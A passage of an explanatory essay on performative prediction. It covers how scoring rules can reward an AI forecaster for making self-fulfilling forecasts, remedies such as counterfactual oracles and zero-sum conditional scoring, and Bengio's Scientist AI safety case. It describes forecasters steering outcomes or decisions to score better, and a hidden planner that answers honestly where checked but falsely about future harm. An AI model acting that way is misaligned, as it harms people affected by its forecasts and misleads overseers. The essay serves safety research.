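The calibrated forecast of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, the worst any forecast can do. A forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected error of only 0.05. Either is slightly wrong, because it leads to a true probability of 5 or 95 percent, but it makes the outcome nearly certain. An AI that accounts for its own influence and picks the forecast with the best expected score will therefore make the bank either very likely to survive or very likely to fail, and the score gives it no reason to prefer survival.

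Squared error, also called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

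In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only calibrated forecast does not score best. If the function that maps forecasts to the event's true probability is smooth and drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never calibrated, unless it lies at the edge of the range. Even a weak influence can cause this. If a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.24 + 0.2p, the calibrated forecast is 30 percent, but a forecast of about 23 percent gets the lowest expected squared error, and the true probability is then about 29 percent.

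The bank run is their example too, but with a more complicated formula:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Here forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all calibrated. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, though one describes a fairly safe bank and the other a bank that will probably fail. The AI can reduce its expected squared error to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain.

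*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the most extreme version of this worry, that a powerful predictor might kill people because the dead are easier to predict than the living. The predictor would need enormous influence and a reason to use it.

### Where the incentive could come from

Fitting a model to past data doesn't reward it for influencing the outcome. If the bank failed last March, training moves the model's forecast for that month closer to 1, and nothing the model outputs can change what happened. The training program computes how a different forecast would change the error, with the outcome held fixed. It doesn't calculate how the bank's customers would have reacted to that forecast.

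Retraining a model on outcomes that its own forecasts influenced doesn't change this, because ordinary retraining still treats each outcome as given. With the first formula, a forecast of 0.9 leads to runs 86 percent of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.86. Runs then happen 82.4 percent of the time, and the forecast keeps moving toward 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, procedures like this end at a calibrated forecast instead of the best-scoring one.

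Retraining can still do harm if several forecasts are calibrated. With the second formula, retraining moves a model that starts at 0.7 up to 0.9 and one that starts at 0.5 down to 0.1. The first model's initial error makes a bank run likely, although nothing in the system was optimizing for one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes the same danger in medicine. If doctors give up on a patient because a model predicted death, the death looks like evidence that the model was right, and retraining leads it to overestimate the risk for similar patients.

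An incentive to influence events appears when something compares forecasts by the results each produced. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. A model might internally estimate how each possible forecast would score and choose the best. A company might run many forecasting models and keep those with the best records, or customers might buy from the most successful forecaster. A model trained only on history might also behave differently once it is in use and can account for its own effect on the outcome.

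Reinforcement learning could also supply the comparison. Suppose a school's AI tells each pupil their probability of passing an exam, the forecasts influence the pupils as they did the bank's customers, and training rewards each forecast by how close it came to that pupil's result. Pupils who hear 0 or 1 mostly get the predicted result, whereas a forecast of 0.5 is equally far from a pass and a fail. Training will therefore favour extreme forecasts, even if nothing in the model represents why they score well.

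### Erased answers and competing forecasters

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper on oracles proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which earns rewards for accuracy only when its answer can't influence the outcome. A device erases some of the oracle's answers at random before anyone reads them. The oracle's reward depends on accuracy only for the erased answers, and is fixed whenever somebody reads the answer. Because the oracle doesn't know in advance whether an answer will be erased, its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody saw it.

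This removes the reason to manipulate readers, but it also changes the question to what would happen if no forecast were published. If the chance of a bank run is 10 percent without a published forecast, the oracle says 10 percent. If people read this, the true probability becomes 14 percent under the first formula. The answer is more useful as a warning, because when the oracle predicts a disaster that people could prevent, they learn what would happen if nobody had warned them. The designers also have to erase enough answers to train the oracle, and they must block every route by which its forecast could spread. If ten newspapers consult copies of the same oracle, erasing one answer achieves little.

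Other researchers have tried to change the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the usual model of forecasting and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, a suitable proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to calibration as one likes. Such rules reward accuracy very unevenly. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to calibration. In their simulations with five outcomes and the ordinary quadratic score, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10.

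Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the government rescues the bank and what will happen if it doesn't. If forecasts affect events only through this decision, a forecast conditional on the decision can't change the outcome it predicts, but it can still change the decision. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result of the chosen action. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the better action only a 20 percent chance of success, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

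Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker considers the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If two forecasters give the same dishonest forecast, each receives zero. If one of them switches to an honest forecast, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the honest forecaster receives about 0.22 while the other loses the same amount. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision toward a predictable action, because this raises both scores equally.

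Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind of scoring can achieve this, so Hudson thinks honest conditional forecasts are very unlikely to arise by accident. A decision-maker with many options doesn't have to ask about each one, since repeatedly halving the list finds the best action quickly. But the options must be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, if a professor asks only about restaurants, the forecasters could still influence which meal the professor chooses.

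Hudson trained small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training account for how forecasts affected the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, the networks became better at predicting the outcome of whatever action was chosen but worse at predicting the outcomes of actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the rule, both accuracy and results kept improving. One version also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it, faster than training them in a setting where forecasts had no influence. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and nobody has reported a test of the rule in a realistic setting.

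### How developers train AI forecasters

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to forecast, mostly on questions whose answers were already known. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) has a model reason through a question several times, ranks the attempts by how close their forecasts came to the real outcome, and trains the model to prefer the better ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards a combination of correct answers and the Brier score, because the Brier score alone gave models little reward for attempting hard questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides environments that replay past events, so agents can research a question as it stood on an earlier date.

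*AlphaBet* (2026), which also uses resolved questions and the Brier score, proves that maximizing the reward is equivalent to closing two gaps: between the information a forecaster could have found and what it did find, and between what it knows and what it reports. The proof excludes a third way to increase the reward, changing the outcome, which is reasonable for questions that are already settled.

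*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions that worry theorists, because it trained models on how their forecasts of real future events turned out. Each evening the system took about 500 questions from public websites, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. Each model searched the web and made four separate forecasts per question. The following evening the system looked up the answers, rewarded each forecast by its Brier score and updated the model. After eight days, all three small models had become more accurate and better calibrated.

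Even this method gives a model almost no incentive to influence events. Most of the questions concern events that an unpublished forecast can't affect. The four forecasts are also scored against the same outcome, so training favours the closest one without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would have caused. Han and colleagues discuss other limitations, including the models' access to betting odds, but not the possibility that a forecast could influence events.

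*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained for long enough on outcomes may drift toward forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. Overconfidence explains this known fault much better than the theory does, although the theory predicts similar behaviour, because the questions have already resolved and the model cannot influence the answers. The paper treats such forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

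Models can at least use the idea that forecasts influence outcomes when someone explains it to them. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, told three leading models about George Soros's theory that market forecasts help create the conditions they describe, then tested them on disguised data from the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. The explanation's effect on accuracy varied by model. The data were historical, so the forecasts could not have moved the markets.

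Hudson's small networks learned to manipulate decisions because their training was designed to reward it. No known published study has found a forecaster of real events doing the same, and no developer is known to have trained one in a way that would reward it. The argument is therefore untested outside artificial environments. Researchers could test it by telling a model that a large audience will see some of its forecasts and that nobody will see the others. An honest forecaster might also give different answers in the two cases, because publication changes the odds. The warning sign would be public forecasts closer to 0 or 1 than the calibrated value.

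### The Scientist AI

The machines discussed so far were mostly ways of thinking about danger, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors use one as the design for an actual system. In 2025 they proposed the Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor with no aims of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released a formal safety case for it in July 2026.

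The predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Ideally, Q should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior and updating it correctly on all the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior over causal models that favours short descriptions. This is close to Solomonoff induction, but the hypotheses are causal models whose claims are expressed in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

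A language model might imitate human drives. To avoid this, the Scientist AI would learn from data that mark every record as either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without listing the acceleration itself as a fact.

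The predictor must then explain why people said what they said. Whenever someone asserts x, a second component called the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and Q must estimate its probability. If a hundred independent laboratories report the same melting point, the simplest explanation is usually that the substance melts at that temperature. Users would ask whether a statement is true rather than what a person would say about it. The marking should also make the system harder to trick, because a message such as "ignore your instructions" would be only a record of something somebody wrote.

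This scheme relies on two assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues defend informally. The first is that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will involve facts about the world. The second is that the predictor will interpret statements marked as facts as intended, even on subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are claims. The first assumption is weakest where many sources share a mistake. If every textbook repeats an error copied from the same book, "x is true" explains the textbooks about as well as "they copied it", and only independent evidence can distinguish the two explanations.

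### Training that ignores consequences

The other main requirement is that training must never reward, penalize or select the predictor because of what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. LawZero illustrates the need for it with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's next result. The footballer can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid giving the predictor a similar motive, so the developers can't even choose between two versions of the predictor by checking which one forecast better after release.

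They also state the condition mathematically. Some ways of relabelling possible futures leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for every future coin toss. Applying any such relabelling to the predictor both before and after a training step must not change the probability of that step. A training process that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail this condition, because after the exchange it would have to favour those that bring about tails. The ideal posterior itself treats relabelled futures alike.

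In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the chance of an upward move. A predictor that treats the two directions alike can't steer the number toward +10 from every position, because a pull toward +10 when the number is 3 requires an equal pull toward −10 when it is −3. It could still steer the number toward zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the safety case does not analyse. Bengio and colleagues admit that the mathematical condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work.

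The rule still lets developers observe what happens after they release a forecast and add that to the next version's data. The new version would get no reward for its predecessor's influence. But as the bank example shows, a series of retrained models can still settle on a harmful, self-fulfilling forecast.

### The guardrail

The predictor never acts. Ordinary, inspectable software called the scaffold asks it questions and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks Q for two more probabilities: that a harmful event chosen by the designers will happen if the answer goes out, and that it will happen if the system says nothing. If h₁ and h₀ are these probabilities, the scaffold calculates

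log(h₁ / (1 − h₁)) − log(h₀ / (1 − h₀))

and withholds the answer if the result reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q thinks it has a 55 percent chance of working and that saying so has a 30 percent chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1 percent, the formula gives about 3.7, and the user gets no prediction.

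Small risks can add up over many answers. If 1,000 answers each raised the result by 0.01 and the effects added, the total increase would be 10, enough to turn a chance of one in a million into about 2 percent. The safety case therefore sets a separate limit for the whole period of use. The designers would have to show that the system stays within this limit, because checking each answer does not guarantee it.

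### The theorem and its assumptions

A predictor is dangerous, in the sense of the theorem, if using it behind the guardrail would raise the chance of the harmful event by more than the overall limit. To estimate how likely training is to produce one, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, the measure of how far a predictor is from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

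probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, because it averages over the bands and the definitions do the rest. Everything therefore depends on whether the following assumptions are true:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, so R is small.
- Training does not favour them much over others with the same loss, so C is small.
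- Nothing in training rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The proof doesn't use this directly, but it is the main reason to expect a small C.
- Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to produce harmful forecasts.
- The guardrail would be adequate, over the whole period of use, if it relied on the ideal posterior.

To show why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. It would have to approve many dangerous replies before many people were seriously harmed. Suppose that 100 users each receive 100 such replies, and that 1 percent of the predictors in a band would wrongly approve any given one. If the errors were independent, the share that approved all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

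The theorem does not assume independence, and without independence the simple estimate means little. A network that tends to underestimate slow, cumulative harm could approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1 percent of the predictors had this fault, R would be at least 1 percent. The safety case acknowledges that dangerous predictors may be much more common than the simple estimate if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

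The assumption about C is also open to doubt. Training could favour dangerous predictors even without a signal in their favour, because it often strengthens properties that no signal directly rewards. In Belrose and Pope's example, a network learns to add numbers that were not in its training data. This generalization is useful, but harmful behaviour could generalize in the same way. Still, the theorem improves on simply counting possibilities, because it compares predictors that are about equally accurate and states exactly how much training would have to favour the dangerous ones.

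An appendix proves a weaker result that does not rely on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that used the ideal posterior. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors produced during training, which are the only ones anyone will be able to build.

### What is missing

Much of the Scientist AI exists only as a specification. The safety case lists requirements for the process of marking text but gives no complete algorithm. Nobody knows how to approximate the ideal posterior efficiently over such a large set of statements, and Bengio and colleagues cannot calculate R or C for any real network. The design also rules out the shortcut of starting from an existing language model, because the predictor is supposed to learn only from marked data.

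The argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself will develop hidden aims. It does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by insufficient data or computing power, attacks by hostile users, or interactions between several predictors. It measures risk by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the real world if the data contain too little about some hazard. It also leaves the designers to define the harmful event.

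### Three objections

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained without regard to its effects can still be accurate when those effects matter, because only the training signal leaves them out. The predictor can still answer questions about what would happen if the scaffold released a particular forecast, and it could learn to do so from small experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes. In the first bank example, the scaffold would try different values of p until it found that 0.5 remains correct when published. In the second, it would find 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and could release 0.1 as the least harmful. If no forecast remained correct, it could release the one that came closest.

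This is a good answer, but choosing 0.1 over 0.9 is still a decision to save the bank. The design moves that decision out of the neural network and into rules that people can read, but that could favour whoever wrote them.

Another objection is that a useful AI must act by running experiments, searching for information and using tools, and that a company whose AI only made predictions might lose to one whose AI could also act. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can do this under explicit rules while the predictor stays disinterested. They warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the incentives they want to exclude.

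The history of tool AI suggests that owners will be tempted to do that, because such training makes agents better at their work. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organization is already working on agents built from the predictor, though the safety case does not cover these agents. LawZero also wants to use the predictor to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block dangerous ones. That use seems more realistic, since those companies could keep their agents.

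The hardest objection is that a planner might form inside a predictor simply because planning helps it predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that a planner could cause serious harm only if it either appeared in the system's explanations of its forecasts, where people could find it, or stayed hidden and made many coordinated errors about safety. Such errors would raise the training loss and, they argue, be extremely rare. They concede that a network may have beliefs it never puts into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of extracting those beliefs.

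Their reply is less convincing for a planner that waits. Training can compare Q's answers with recorded facts and check that they are consistent, but nobody knows what the ideal posterior would answer about future harm. A planner might therefore answer accurately and consistently wherever training can check, and still give false answers about future harm.

The hostile hypotheses in Christiano's argument pose a different problem because they would corrupt the ideal posterior itself, so approximating it more closely would not help. Bengio and colleagues say that if a hidden malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, questions about the explanation would reveal it, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the posterior would assign a high probability to harm by the agent. This is plausible for hypotheses that explicitly describe an agent in the world. In Christiano's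 version, however, the hostile program also produces the forecasts of harm, and it could make them falsely low.

### Proposed experiments

Researchers could test some of the assumptions before building the full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a predictor about pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are marked as facts or as claims, and checking whether its answers stay consistent when the wording or the language changes. Researchers could also train an existing language model further on marked data and see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. That model would not meet the design's requirements, but the experiment would take far fewer resources than training a predictor from scratch.

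To test the theorem's assumptions, researchers could train many small predictors from different random starting points, group them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. If they found many, R could not be as small as the argument requires. Finding none would prove little, because a failure rate of one in a billion would not show up in a few thousand training runs. Researchers could also check whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its corrections, helps identify the dangerous predictors within a band. If it does, training might favour them by accident and C could be large.
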